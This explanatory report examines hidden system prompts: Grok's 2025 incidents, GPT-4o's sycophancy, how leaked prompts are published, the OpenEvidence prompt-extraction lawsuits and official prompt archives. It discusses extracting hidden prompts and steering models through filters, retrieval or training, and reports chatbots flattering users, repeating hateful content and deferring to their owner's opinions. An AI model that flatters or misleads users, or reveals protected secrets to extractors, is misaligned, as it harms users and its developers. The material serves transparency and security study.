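Testers also need the exact wording of the instruction. Kröger and Barkett wanted a real case of biased prompting but could not use Grok's "white genocide" episode because xAI never published the modified prompt. Trying the supposed wording on another model would show what such an instruction can do, but not whether it caused Grok's behaviour that day.

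### What a hidden sentence can change

Controlled experiments leave little doubt that system prompts can slant answers, sometimes in ways that a reader of the prompt would not expect. In *Position is Power*, Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) tested six commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They told each model, in either the system prompt or the user's message, that its user belonged to one of 50 groups, such as Christians, socialists or people with a disability. They then asked it to describe each group and measured how much the negativity of each description varied with the user's stated group.

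For five of the six models, responses varied more when the system prompt identified the user's politics than when users did so in their own messages. The difference was largest for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and GPT-4o-mini showed practically none. Claude described centrists as people who prop up economic inequality when the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, and as lacking courage when it identified the user as a nationalist. When the users identified themselves, both got much the same neutral description of centrists as people in the middle of the political spectrum.

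The researchers also had the models rank cases in 40 situations, such as patients waiting for an organ. Information about the user changed the rankings, although it should not have mattered. For every model except Claude 3.5 Haiku, the rankings moved further from the original order when this information was in the system prompt.

The comparison is flawed because the system prompt also told the model to answer in a way that "stays true to the nature of this identity", while the user's message said only who the user was. Some of the difference may come from that extra instruction rather than from where the information about the user was placed. The side effects matter more to someone judging a leaked prompt. A sentence about the user changed how models described other people and whom they prioritised for treatment, which nobody could have predicted from reading it.

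### Grok in May 2025

On 14 May 2025, people asked Grok about a baseball player's salary and the renaming of a streaming service, and it replied with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces xAI's explanation that at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, someone made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the bot that answers posts on X. According to xAI, the change directed the bot to give a specific response on a political topic.

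xAI's admission establishes that an instruction of some kind existed. The effect is also fairly clear without a formal test, because a question about baseball gives a chatbot no ordinary reason to discuss South African farm murders. Platformer reports that the remarks stopped within hours. As for intent, xAI's account implies that somebody wanted Grok to take a certain line on South Africa. It is less likely that this person wanted Grok to raise the subject in answers about baseball, which exposed the change almost at once.

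The wording of the instruction is much less certain. The text in circulation came from Grok, and it instructed the chatbot to reflect the "white genocide" narrative "even if the query is unrelated". That clause explains the strange replies perfectly, which is a reason for caution, because a model explaining its own behaviour with the uproar already in its search results might well invent such a clause.

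The instruction may not have been in the main prompt either. Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, suspected that a separate program searched the web and X and passed Grok a "Post Analysis" to use in its reply. Futurism reports that Fraser believed xAI had given the instruction to that program. If so, extracting Grok's system prompt would not have revealed it. Fraser's evidence was that Grok had mentioned a Post Analysis several times, so his theory also depends on what the model wrote about itself. xAI's phrase "the Grok response bot's prompt" could refer to the main prompt or to the separate program's instructions. AI Futures acknowledge in a footnote that if the instruction came through another tool, publishing the prompt would not have exposed it.

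### Grok in July 2025

Two months later, Grok praised Hitler, posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". The cause is harder to identify in this case because xAI had made several changes in quick succession.

| Date, Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| 6–7 July (reports differ) | xAI adds lines to Grok's published prompt: assume that subjective views from the media are biased, and do not shy away from politically incorrect claims that are well substantiated |
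| 7 July, about 11 p.m. | A separate code update brings back old instructions that xAI had dropped |
| 8 July | The antisemitic posts spread; xAI deletes the line about politically incorrect claims and pauses Grok's replies |
| 11 July | xAI apologises and names the instructions it holds responsible |

The published line permitting Grok to be politically incorrect was the obvious suspect. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, noted that the antisemitic posts came after that edit, though she thought Grok's training and the material it gathers had probably contributed too. xAI blamed three other lines, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025): that Grok was not afraid to offend the politically correct, that it should reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and that it should reply like a human and be engaging.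 The first was the line Willison found missing from xAI's published prompts, so a reader who relied on those prompts would have suspected the wrong one.

xAI said it had identified the lines through "ablations", which means removing parts of the input to see what changes. That is a with-and-without test, run by the only company with access to the whole system. But xAI gave no figures, and its explanation suited it, since a stray code update implies that nobody had wanted the result. It put a similar permission to be politically incorrect back into the prompt on 12 July, which suggests that it did believe the cause lay elsewhere.

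According to xAI, the lines caused harm in combination with other people's posts, because the instruction to match the tone of a thread led Grok to repeat the hatred in hateful threads. The same instruction would do little harm in a thread about cooking. A test that used only neutral questions, outside any thread, might therefore not have revealed the problem, so testers have to include the circumstances in which an instruction applies.

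Training also mattered. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that models learn from unfiltered online text and do not precisely understand their system prompts (*Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*, 2025). To him, the changes to Grok seemed to have made it more likely to reproduce toxic material it had already learnt.

The published edits may have shifted Grok's ordinary political answers to the right. Users were complaining of this by the morning of 8 July, and Grok had recently told someone that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental". *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) quotes Lucas Hansen of the non-profit CivAI, who attributed the shift to the new prompt.

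The New York Times later tested this in the closest thing to an outside comparison of Grok with and without the instructions. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, reporters put 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, to Grok through its programming interface, using successive versions of the published prompt. By the 11 July version, more than half the answers had moved to the right. When asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to say under the 16 May prompt but named the left under the July one. A business version of Grok without these prompts gave more neutral answers.

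The newspaper replaced whole prompts, so its results show the effect of each version and not of any single line. They also show limits to what a prompt can do. The Decoder reports that answers on social questions such as abortion still leaned left, and heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk’s recent "corrections"* says they had moved further left.

The evidence of intent also differs between the two July behaviours. In June Musk publicly accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" over an answer about political violence and promised to fix it, and weeks later Grok's prompt included an instruction to assume that media views were biased. That is good evidence that the company wanted the shift in political answers. Nobody has produced comparable evidence that it wanted the antisemitic posts. Neumann and colleagues, in their 2026 study of what users think of prompts, write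 that xAI blamed "unauthorized changes" in July, but xAI gave that explanation for the May incident and blamed its own update for the July one.

### Behaviour that no instruction asked for

Grok 4, which xAI released on 9 July 2025, sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before giving its own. Willison (*Grok*, 2025) asked it for a one-word answer on who it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. It searched X for Musk's posts and answered "Israel". When another user asked the same question, it searched for Grok's own earlier statements and answered "Palestine".

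Willison got Grok to print its system prompt and the instructions for its search tool. Neither mentioned Musk, though readers who knew about February might have expected the prompt to tell Grok to consult its owner. He guessed that Grok had information that xAI built it and that Musk owned xAI, and that this led it to look up Musk when a question called for an opinion. Changing "who do you support" to "who should one support" produced a long comparison of both sides' arguments with no one-word answer. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* adds that Grok also looked up Musk when asked about abortion and immigration, but not when asked for the best type of mango.

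On 15 July xAI gave much the same explanation. It said the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said to align itself with the company. The explanation is believable because Willison had reached it independently from evidence that others could check. The closest thing to a cause in the prompt was the line identifying the chatbot as Grok 4, built by xAI, which nobody reading the prompt would have recognised as steering its answers.

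xAI dealt with the problem by adding an instruction to the prompt to answer from independent analysis. Willison also records its fix for a related fault. Asked for its surname, Grok 4 had searched the web, found jokes about the previous week and answered "MechaHitler". So the name came back through search results after xAI had removed the instructions it blamed for the original posts.

GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025 came mainly from training. OpenAI finished releasing an update to the model on 25 April, and ChatGPT began to agree with users too readily, endorsing their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had combined several changes to training, one of which rewarded the model for answers that users had given a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had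 kept flattery in check. It adds that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations sometimes made the problem worse.

By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It edited the system prompt that night to reduce the harm quickly, and on Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours. Adding a line to a prompt can improve a chatbot's behaviour even if the prompt did not cause the problem. Anyone who extracted ChatGPT's prompt that Monday could have found the temporary remedy, but it would not have shown them the cause of the fault, which had arisen elsewhere.

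OpenAI wanted answers that users liked, but nothing in its account suggests that it wanted ChatGPT to encourage their impulsive decisions. Before the release, some of its expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but the company released it anyway because its measurements looked good.

### Whether steering moves out of reach

If companies know that people read their prompts, they may steer their chatbots in other ways. AI Futures warns that a patient company could train a bias into its model. A company could also introduce bias through filters or retrieved text, so prompt transparency might expose only clumsy companies.

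Such steering is technically possible. In 2024 Anthropic released a demonstration version of Claude that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. According to Platformer, the company had found the part of the model that represented the bridge and amplified it, so the behaviour did not depend on any instruction in a prompt.

xAI has also turned to training. On 12 July 2025 Musk wrote that he had spent several hours trying to fix Grok through its system prompt, but that too much "garbage" was coming in from the underlying model. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025) quotes the post, in which he said that the next underlying model should be much better. Musk had already asked his followers on X for "divisive facts" to use in training Grok, according to the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, in *‘Garbage in, garbage out’ behind AI’s Nazi meltdown*.

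A chatbot can also pick up a political slant from the articles it retrieves, without any instruction to do so and even if its own developer has no political aim. In October 2025 xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopaedia that its language model writes, and Tech Policy Press' *Grok is an Epistemic Weapon* describes it as a source of training data for Grok as well. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026) reports that AI systems had cited it about 356,000 times by March 2026, and that early studies found it further to the right than Wikipedia.

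None of this shows that leaks caused the change. Musk said publicly that he was turning to the underlying model because editing the prompt had not worked. The Times's results on social questions fit that explanation, because a company that wants to change those answers has a reason to retrain its model whether or not anyone reads the prompt.

AI Futures replies that training is too slow for steering a model on impulse. It also expects that if a company published one set of values while secretly training its model on another, someone on the training team would expose it. It thinks the company would then face at least securities fraud charges, and it wants laws to protect such whistleblowers.

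The GPT-4o update supports the point about speed, since OpenAI edited the prompt in one night but needed about a day just to restore an old model. It gives less reason to rely on staff as a safeguard, because OpenAI released the update despite some testers' doubts, after automated evaluations, expert testing and a trial with users. But the people involved were dealing with an accident, and they might have reacted differently to a deliberate attempt to favour a politician.

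The reply is weaker for routes that don't involve training. If Fraser was right about May 2025, someone steered Grok through a second program's instructions, which a person can edit as quickly as the main prompt. WhatsApp's notes were in its help pages. A filter is also separate from the model, so a company can change it without retraining. Few people need to know about such changes, and an accurate copy of the main prompt will not reveal them.

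Steering through any of these routes still has to affect the answers, which outsiders can measure. Timoneda found that when Grok 3 took a position on abortion in February 2026, it moved towards both liberal and conservative users. By July, Grok 4.3 moved only towards conservatives. If he had counted refusals as neutral, the average would hardly have changed, from 5.10 to 4.72 on a ten-point scale. He could not tell from the conversations whether xAI had intended the change or it was a side effect of other training decisions.

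## Publishing a leak, and how developers respond

Someone who has extracted a prompt and is convinced it is genuine must decide how much to publish, what to remove, and whether to tell the developer first. These choices affect whether others can check the text, and occasionally whether publishing it hurts anyone.

### What to publish and what to record

Publishing the full text is usually most useful, because readers need the lines around a disputed instruction to interpret it. A screenshot of Grok's February 2025 instructions cropped to the sentence about Musk and Trump would have left out the time stamp and the clue that the sentence appeared below the search results.

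A long prompt also contains thousands of words about tools that are irrelevant to the dispute and may help rivals or attackers. One compromise is to publish the whole block around the disputed line, mark every cut, and keep the unedited text for any journalist or researcher who wants to check it.

Anyone publishing a leaked prompt should always remove passwords and access keys, because they put the company's systems and customers at risk and contain no information about steering. The text may also include the leaker's own details. For example, if the furniture shop's chatbot looks up a customer's order and the customer then asks it to print everything it has received, the result could include the customer's home address. Marking each cut with a label, such as "access key removed", lets readers know what kind of text is missing.

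Other people can repeat an extraction only if they know how it came about.

| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Date, time and time zone | The developer may rewrite the prompt the same week |
| Product, model version, and whether it was the app or the API | The same model can receive different instructions in each |
| Account type, country and language | Companies may vary prompts between groups of users |
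| Whether web search, memory and saved preferences were on | Search can bring in an earlier leak, and preferences add the user's own text |
| The whole conversation and the number of failed attempts | Some instructions appear only after a particular kind of question |
| The general method | A direct copy, a translation and a reconstruction are not equally reliable |

Deciding whether to publish the exact wording of the request is harder, because the wording helps both people who want to check the leak and people who want to attack the product. One prompt archive's *Security Notice*, hosted on Mintlify, advises researchers to describe the type of weakness but leave out the detailed steps. A leaker who follows this advice can still send the wording privately to someone who wants to repeat the extraction.

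### When to tell the developer first

Security researchers often tell a company about a flaw before they tell the public. The *Security Notice* recommends giving the company 90 days to fix it. Waiting makes sense if the system prompt contains a working password or shows how to reach a customer database, because strangers could use that information before the company had fixed the problem.

If users tell a developer before publishing that they have found steering in its prompt, the developer can remove the evidence. Outsiders can't extract a sentence once it has been deleted, and a prompt could change many times during a 90-day wait. WhatsApp's notes to its chatbot disappeared after WIRED asked about them, and their wording is certain only because Redact and the Internet Archive had already saved copies.

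A web archive can preserve a page, but it can't be used to extract a system prompt that the company has since changed. A leaker who suspects steering should therefore have someone else repeat the extraction from another account before the company hears about it. After that, the leaker risks little by asking the company for comment, and a day or two is usually long enough to wait. The company may have an innocent explanation, as OpenAI did for the line about goblins in its prompt.

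If a system prompt contains both a password and an instruction that shapes the model's answers, the leaker can report the password to the developer immediately, redact it from the published text, and publish the instruction without waiting for a fix.

### How much harm a leak does

Developers mainly object that leaks help people get round safeguards and let rivals copy their work. On the first point, Nayan and colleagues argue that an exposed prompt can reveal how a product works, weaken its safety controls and help attackers plan their next step. Their experiments measure how much text leaks, but not what anyone does with it afterwards. The *Security Notice* makes both arguments, but the archive behind it has partnered with ZeroLeaks, a service that audits AI products for leaks, so the archive has a reason to stress the danger.

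The risk to safeguards depends on what other protections the developer has put in place. Suppose the furniture shop's chatbot can issue refunds, and its prompt instructs it to approve any claim under £200 without asking a manager. If the payment system checks each claim against the order, customers who have read the leaked prompt gain very little. Without that check or another like it, they know how much they can claim. But the shop would have been at risk even before the leak, since a persistent customer could have found the limit by trying different amounts.

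OWASP, the non-profit that ranks software risks, similarly advises developers not to treat a system prompt as a secret or a security control. Its 2026 list extends this advice to everything hidden that the model receives, under the name "hidden context exposure". The new entry covers inferring or reconstructing the text as well as copying it, as Eric explains. In it, OWASP tells developers to assume that people may discover the text, to keep passwords out of it, and not to rely on it alone to enforce rules or decide who may do what. OWASP also says such exposure can make other attacks worse, even when it is neither the entry point nor the final damage.

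Eric ran a small test of the wider definition by putting the same invented policy in four places: a system message, a block labelled as developer instructions, a retrieved note and a tool description. In 20 requests for the hidden text, five for each place, Google's Gemma 4 revealed at least two of the policy's three facts 19 times. In 20 ordinary requests, it revealed nothing. A search for an exact code from the policy found only ten of the 19 leaks, because the model had added backslashes to the code in the other nine. The evidence is limited to one model and 20 requests for the text, but moving the text out of the system message did little to protect it.

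Hidden context exposure ranks eighth of ten on OWASP's 2026 list, one place lower than its narrower predecessor in 2025. The security company Invicti reports that the ranking is based mainly on a community vote, which OWASP checked against a collection of 7,714 real incidents, 6,639 of them detailed enough to classify. According to SC Media, the top three risks are prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information, and giving AI systems too much power to act. Leaked instructions matter most to security when they make one of these three risks worse.

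Some companies think a copied prompt is worth little by itself. Vercel makes v0, a chatbot that builds whole applications. After someone leaked its prompts, Vercel's chief technology officer, Malte Ubl, wrote that the company had at first been "paranoid about protecting the prompt" and had added complicated processing before and after the model, but had since dropped that approach entirely. Willison's *Leaked system prompts from Vercel v0* quotes Ubl as saying that having the prompt without the company's tests, models and user interface is "like getting a broken ASML machine without a manual". (ASML makes the machines that print advanced computer chips.) Ubl had a reason to play down a leak he couldn't undo, but by his account Vercel had already acted on this view.

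Rivals do copy leaked prompts, but the parts most useful to them are well-made tool instructions, which usually matter least to the public. An instruction to ignore critics of the model's owner is useless to a competitor, and hiding it doesn't protect users from attack, so neither copying nor security is a good reason to keep that kind of instruction secret.

### How developers respond

Companies often combine several responses, so some rows of this table describe more than one.

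| Response | Case | Speed | What the company admitted | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm, reverse and blame an employee | xAI, February 2025 | Same day | The instruction was real, and review had missed it | The line went; official publication came only after another scandal in May |
| Remove silently, then blame a bug | WhatsApp, October 2026 | Notes gone within ten days of their discovery; explanation reported the next day | They were instructions for its support chatbot | The notes left the public pages |
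| Make the model refuse | Microsoft, February 2023 | Original request blocked within two days | At first nothing; after six days, that the rules were genuine | Kevin Liu soon found another request that worked |
| Stop protecting the prompt | Vercel | Before Ubl commented on the leak | It had once been "paranoid" about secrecy | Vercel gave up its elaborate protection |
| Warn users | OpenAI, 2024 | Soon after the model's release | Nothing about the hidden text | Users who persisted risked losing access |
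| Sue | OpenEvidence, 2025 | About three and a half months after the disputed chat | Nothing about the prompt's contents | OpenEvidence blocked accounts and added barriers; the case ended without a ruling |

A company that removes leaked text may still be using the instruction. Fixing the bug that WhatsApp blamed would take its notes off the public pages, but the support chatbot might still receive them by another route. To find out, someone would have to lock themselves out of an account and ask the chatbot for help, ideally many times.

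Making a model refuse to reveal its system prompt addresses only the disclosure. If the prompt steers the model's answers, those answers stay the same, and users have more trouble finding out why the model gives them.

In 2024, OpenAI warned users against trying to extract the hidden reasoning that its o1-preview model, code-named Strawberry, produced before answering. Landymore, in *OpenAI Threatening to Ban Users for Asking Strawberry About Its Reasoning*, quotes a warning that further violations could lead to "loss of access to GPT-4o with Reasoning". Although a model's reasoning is separate from its system prompt, it can quote the prompt, as Grok's did a few months later. Such a threat discourages the people most likely to check a product, and the company doesn't have to discuss what it is hiding.

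### OpenEvidence v. Pathway Medical

The most closely watched lawsuit over prompt extraction was between two medical companies, OpenEvidence and Pathway Medical. OpenEvidence, based in Cambridge, Massachusetts, runs a chatbot that answers doctors' questions from published research. The public has limited access, while health professionals get full access for free. Those in the United States normally register with an official number, their National Provider Identifier. On 26 February 2025, OpenEvidence sued Pathway, a Canadian competitor, and its co-founder and chief medical officer, Louis Mullie, in federal court in Massachusetts.

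In its *Complaint for Misappropriation of Trade Secrets* (2025), OpenEvidence accused the defendants of trying dozens of times over many months to make its chatbot reveal confidential information. Mullie allegedly mixed requests for the system prompt with ordinary questions about drugs, and registered with the identifier of a medical professional in Pensacola, Florida. At one point he typed a taunt that gamers use against a beaten opponent, which OpenEvidence cited as a sign that he knew he was doing wrong. The company also alleged that Pathway used the site again after receiving a demand to stop.

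OpenEvidence called the prompt one of its "crown jewels" and described it as code representing the model's underlying algorithms. That overstates what a prompt contains, because a rival who copies the prompt does not get the model's weights or the software around the model.

OpenEvidence accepted that competitors test each other's products. It compared normal testing to a soda maker tasting a rival's drink, and extraction to sneaking into the rival's premises for the recipe. But the second comparison assumes what the court had to decide. Mullie was typing into a chatbot that OpenEvidence had put online, and any system prompt he received would have come from that chatbot.

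On 16 June, Pathway asked the court to dismiss the case. Its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) describes a much smaller event, a single 15-minute chat in November 2024 that obtained nothing. OpenEvidence had left the chatbot's replies out of its complaint. According to Pathway, they were all versions of a statement that the question was outside the service's scope. One chat can contain many attempts, but 15 minutes is hard to reconcile with a campaign lasting months.

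Pathway added that Mullie, as a Canadian doctor, had no American identifier, and that he had registered under his real name and email address. It alleged that OpenEvidence's technical lead of engineering had posed as a doctor to open a Pathway account. It also objected to the scale of OpenEvidence's demands, which included access to Pathway's source code and the destruction of its products.

The court never decided who was right. OpenEvidence filed an amended complaint on 21 August 2025, according to the legal commentary site JD Supra. That month Doximity, a telehealth company that OpenEvidence was already suing, announced that it was buying Pathway. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) reports that OpenEvidence dropped the Pathway case on 23 October. It did so "without prejudice", which left it free to sue again, and said it would pursue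 the same allegations against Doximity.

OpenEvidence had a third suit, against Veracity Health, over similar allegations. The two companies told a California court on 31 October 2025 that they had reached a settlement, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025). The Doximity dispute grew more bitter, and that November two rivals accused OpenEvidence of using the courts for "deceit, harassment and defamation", according to the case history in Law360's *OpenEvidence Inc. v. Doximity, Inc. et al* (2025). *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle* (Hughes, 2026) reports that this dispute also ended in a settlement, in October 2026. None of the three suits reached a final judgment on whether talking a chatbot into revealing its prompt is theft.

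### What the law leaves open

The arguments in the Pathway case still show which American laws a company might use against someone who extracts a prompt. Pathway's main defence was that it had obtained nothing, a defence unavailable to someone who publishes a prompt.

| Law | Pathway's defence | Position of a user who publishes a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | OpenEvidence did not describe the secret, and Pathway never obtained it | Weaker: the user has obtained the text and disclosed it |
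| Computer misuse | The site was public, Pathway took nothing, and no computer suffered damage | Fairly strong on a public site; weaker with a false identity |
| Terms of use | Visitors never had to accept the terms, and the chat caused no loss | Weaker if the user accepted the terms when registering |
| Bypassing copy protection | Logging in and typing questions breaks no digital lock | Probably similar, though two government agencies disagree |

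The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act protects information only if the owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because others don't know it and can't easily discover it by proper means. In response to OpenEvidence's trade-secret claim, Pathway Medical argued that OpenEvidence had used metaphors such as "blueprint" and "brain" instead of describing its prompt, and had not shown the prompt to the court even under seal. Pathway also argued that a system prompt is not automatically a trade secret, noting that Anthropic publishes its own. Lawyers and law professors found the trade-secret claim the most interesting part of the suit, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit* (2025).

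Much depends on whether extraction is a "proper means" of finding something out. Taking apart a product you have bought to see how it works is generally proper, and extraction could be the equivalent for a chatbot. But the Massachusetts chapter of Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026*, by lawyers at Weil, Gotshal & Manges, says courts may call it improper, especially if it breaks the product's terms of use. Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* considers it an open question whether breaking the terms makes the related practice of collecting a model's answers in bulk improper.

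The closest precedent that Beck Reed Riden discusses is *Compulife v. Newman*, in which a bot collected more than 43 million insurance quotes from a public website in four days. The appeals court held that taking public quotes on that scale could still be misappropriation. Extracting one prompt by hand is very different, although the company may value that text highly.

Trade secret law requires companies to take reasonable measures to protect their secrets, which gives them a legal reason to guard their prompts. OpenEvidence cited its terms of use, encryption, training the model to resist extraction, and confidentiality agreements with staff as such measures. Chambers warns that if users can gain access with an easily obtained identifier, defendants will argue that access was effectively unrestricted. It advises companies to test their products against extraction and keep logs. A company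 would struggle to call its prompt a trade secret later if it let users read it, as Vercel does, or if the prompt had been in public archives for months.

**Computer misuse.** The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids obtaining information by accessing a computer without authorisation or by going beyond the access allowed. Because the Act carries criminal penalties, courts tend to read it narrowly. Pathway cited appeals court decisions that the Act does not cover public websites and that breaking a site's terms is not enough by itself to violate it. It added that the cost of blocking Pathway's accounts did not count as damage to OpenEvidence's computers.

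These arguments are strongest for someone who uses a product as any visitor can. The alleged use of another person's identifier was probably the most serious part of the case against Mullie, and a user looking for steering doesn't need to do anything like that. Pathway replied that Mullie could have typed the same questions without an account.

**Terms of use.** A company doesn't need to go to court to close the account of a user who breaks its terms. To win damages for breach of contract, it generally has to show that the user agreed to the terms and that the breach caused a loss. Pathway argued that the terms did not bind unregistered visitors to OpenEvidence because they never had to click "accept". That argument is less convincing for Mullie, who had registered. The argument about loss was stronger, since OpenEvidence had described no specific harm from the chat beyond the cost of its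 countermeasures.

### What protects good-faith researchers

OpenEvidence also relied on section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids people to bypass technical locks on copyrighted works. The US Copyright Office considers exceptions every three years, and in 2024 researchers asked for one to cover testing the trustworthiness of AI systems. In its *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the Office concluded that they probably didn't need one, because a system processes an adversarial prompt in the same way as any other and the user therefore bypasses no lock. It also feared that granting an exception would imply that such research was otherwise illegal.

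The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, another federal agency, disagreed, arguing that getting a model to reveal a system prompt it was trained to withhold does bypass a technical lock. The Copyright Office replied that such prompting, as the researchers had described it, was unlikely to do so. The Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, adopted the Office's recommendations in full, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024). Researchers therefore have an official opinion in their favour but no exemption to rely on if a court disagrees with it.

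The Copyright Office also wanted evidence that the law had stopped any research, and found no specific example. It did find that companies had closed researchers' accounts. One research team left Baidu's Ernie chatbot out of its main study because repeated attempts to get around the safeguards led to suspension. The image generator Midjourney banned a man who was investigating whether such systems copied other people's work. He opened two more accounts and finished the project. Midjourney banned those accounts too and kept his subscription fees.

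Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, argue that the implied threat of a ban discourages independent safety research, and that AI safety researchers lack protections that security researchers have. In 2022 the US Justice Department announced that it would no longer seek criminal charges under the computer-misuse law for good-faith security research, as CyberScoop reports. That policy applies to federal prosecutors, so it would not have stopped a private suit like OpenEvidence's, and someone looking for political bias may not count as a security researcher.

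Companies can offer researchers protection themselves. OpenAI invites hackers acting in good faith to report security flaws and pays for some findings. In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), which runs such reward programmes for many companies, launched a standard promise that AI developers can make to people who test their systems in good faith. The promise explicitly authorises the testing, so it would help protect researchers from both bans and lawsuits, but only at companies that adopt it.

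The guidance for HackerOne's existing promise to security researchers excludes extortion, and asks anyone planning something borderline to check first with the company whose system they are testing. That is sensible for someone who might break into a database. But if a user suspects that a chatbot has instructions to protect its owner, asking first would alert the company, which could delete those instructions before the user extracted them.

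## Official publication, and how leaks check it

When a developer publishes its own prompts, users don't have to extract them, and readers don't have to wonder whether the model invented the text. Readers still need to know whether the published text is complete and current, and whether the model receives it. Only the developer can see that directly, so outsiders use leaks to check.

### What developers publish

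Anthropic has published system prompts for Claude's chat apps since August 2024, according to the Future of Life Institute, and the oldest one dates from July 2024. Each model now has its own page with dated versions of its prompt. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) regrets that the company publishes nothing similar for Claude Code or Cowork, its desktop assistant for office work.

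The published prompt also omits tool descriptions. In *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, Willison (2026) got them by asking Claude, which listed 23 tools, ranging from weather and sports lookups to a search of the user's past chats. He thought these descriptions arguably mattered more than the published prompt to anyone who wants to make full use of the product.

Anthropic has become more open about these limits. An older copy of its index page explained that the prompts didn't apply to the API, but didn't mention that some chats used other versions. The current page mentions this, so readers are now less likely to mistake the published text for the only version.

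xAI opened its GitHub repository in May 2025. By that November it held prompts for Grok 3, for Grok 4 on xAI's website and on X, for the bot that answers posts, and for a function that explains them. It also held the text that xAI adds to requests made through its API. OpenAI adds hidden text to GPT-5's API requests as well, but it had not documented that text when Willison, in *55 posts tagged “system-prompts”*, asked for an official description in August 2025.

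The Future of Life Institute's November 2025 survey found no transparency about the prompts of leading systems at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta. It also found none at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba, the three Chinese developers it covered.

Coding tools are an exception, because some companies publish a tool's full source code, including its prompts. OpenAI does this for Codex CLI, and Mistral did it for its Vibe agent in December 2025. But those prompts are mostly operational. For ChatGPT and Gemini, readers still depend on unofficial collections such as Johnson's. Context Awesome's *system_prompts_leaks* lists Johnson's copies of the prompts for GPT-6 Astra in ChatGPT and for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

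In late 2026 Anthropic's archive is active, with an entry for Claude Opus 5 dated 9 November. The state of xAI's repository is less certain. Willison wrote in April 2026 that Anthropic was the only major lab publishing the prompts of its chat products, and he did not explain why xAI didn't count. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts* still listed the repository about a year after its creation, with 4,135 stars, but stars don't show whether the files match the current Grok. Anyone relying on a file should compare the date of its last change with the release date of the current Grok model. A file older than the model may be out of date, though the prompt may simply not have changed.

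### What a dated archive shows

An official archive can show when a rule appeared, which a single leak cannot. Willison has turned Anthropic's published prompts into a timeline on GitHub that a program updates daily. The program uses an OpenAI model to summarise each change, because he worries that Claude's own prompt might influence how Claude describes the change.

Claude Fable 5.1's prompt, for example, gained a long section forbidding Claude to reproduce song lyrics, poems or passages from books, except songs and poems first published before 1929. The section appeared within days of the news that two music publishers, Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell, were suing Anthropic for training on databases of lyrics. Willison doubted that this was a coincidence. The rule protects the company from lawsuits, and readers could see it without having to extract the prompt.

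The archive also records political instructions. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the Indonesian edition of its page for that model, gives the prompts in English. The version of 30 October, four days before the US midterm elections, tells Claude to discuss all politicians and parties with the same willingness, effort and tone. The version of 9 November adds that, when helping people decide how to vote, Claude may name a candidate who fits their views but may not name a party or fill in the ballot. Readers who think these rules favour one side can quote the exact wording and test it.

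Some lines in system prompts look political but have a technical purpose. The prompt for Claude Opus 4.6 stated that Donald Trump was president and gave the date of his inauguration. According to Willison, Claude would otherwise have denied that Trump was president, because its training data ended too early. Anthropic dropped the line for Opus 4.7, whose knowledge ran to January 2026. The removal supports Willison's explanation. A reader with only a leaked copy of the earlier prompt would not have known that the line was later removed.

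An archive of prompts may not include the reasons for changes. According to the Opus 5 prompts of 24 July and 30 October, Fable had extra safety measures for biology, cybersecurity and "LLM R&D" (research on language models). The 9 November version, which describes the newer Fable 5.2, lists only biology and cybersecurity, and the page gives no reason for the difference.

### Checking Claude Opus 5

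A reader can check an official prompt against an extracted one by finding the official version for the same product and date, then marking every passage that appears in only one of the two texts. Each such passage may be a tool description, a difference between versions, or a rule the company has not disclosed.

A leak of Claude Opus 5's instructions in July 2026 ran to about 200,000 characters. Anthropic's first published version, dated 24 July, has roughly 22,000, or 11% of that. Even if the leak reproduces all of the official text, some 178,000 characters still need explaining.

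The date matters because Anthropic has revised the prompt twice since July. The table shows which parts of the 9 November text were in the earlier versions.

| Passage in the official text of 9 November | In the 30 October version? | In the 24 July version? |
|---|---|---|
| Helping someone decide how to vote | No | No |
| Treating politicians and parties alike | Yes | No |
| Doses of children's medicines | Yes | No |
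| Avoiding mannered phrases | Yes | No |
| Responding to signs of mania or psychosis | Yes | Yes |
| Refusing to write malicious code | Yes | Yes |

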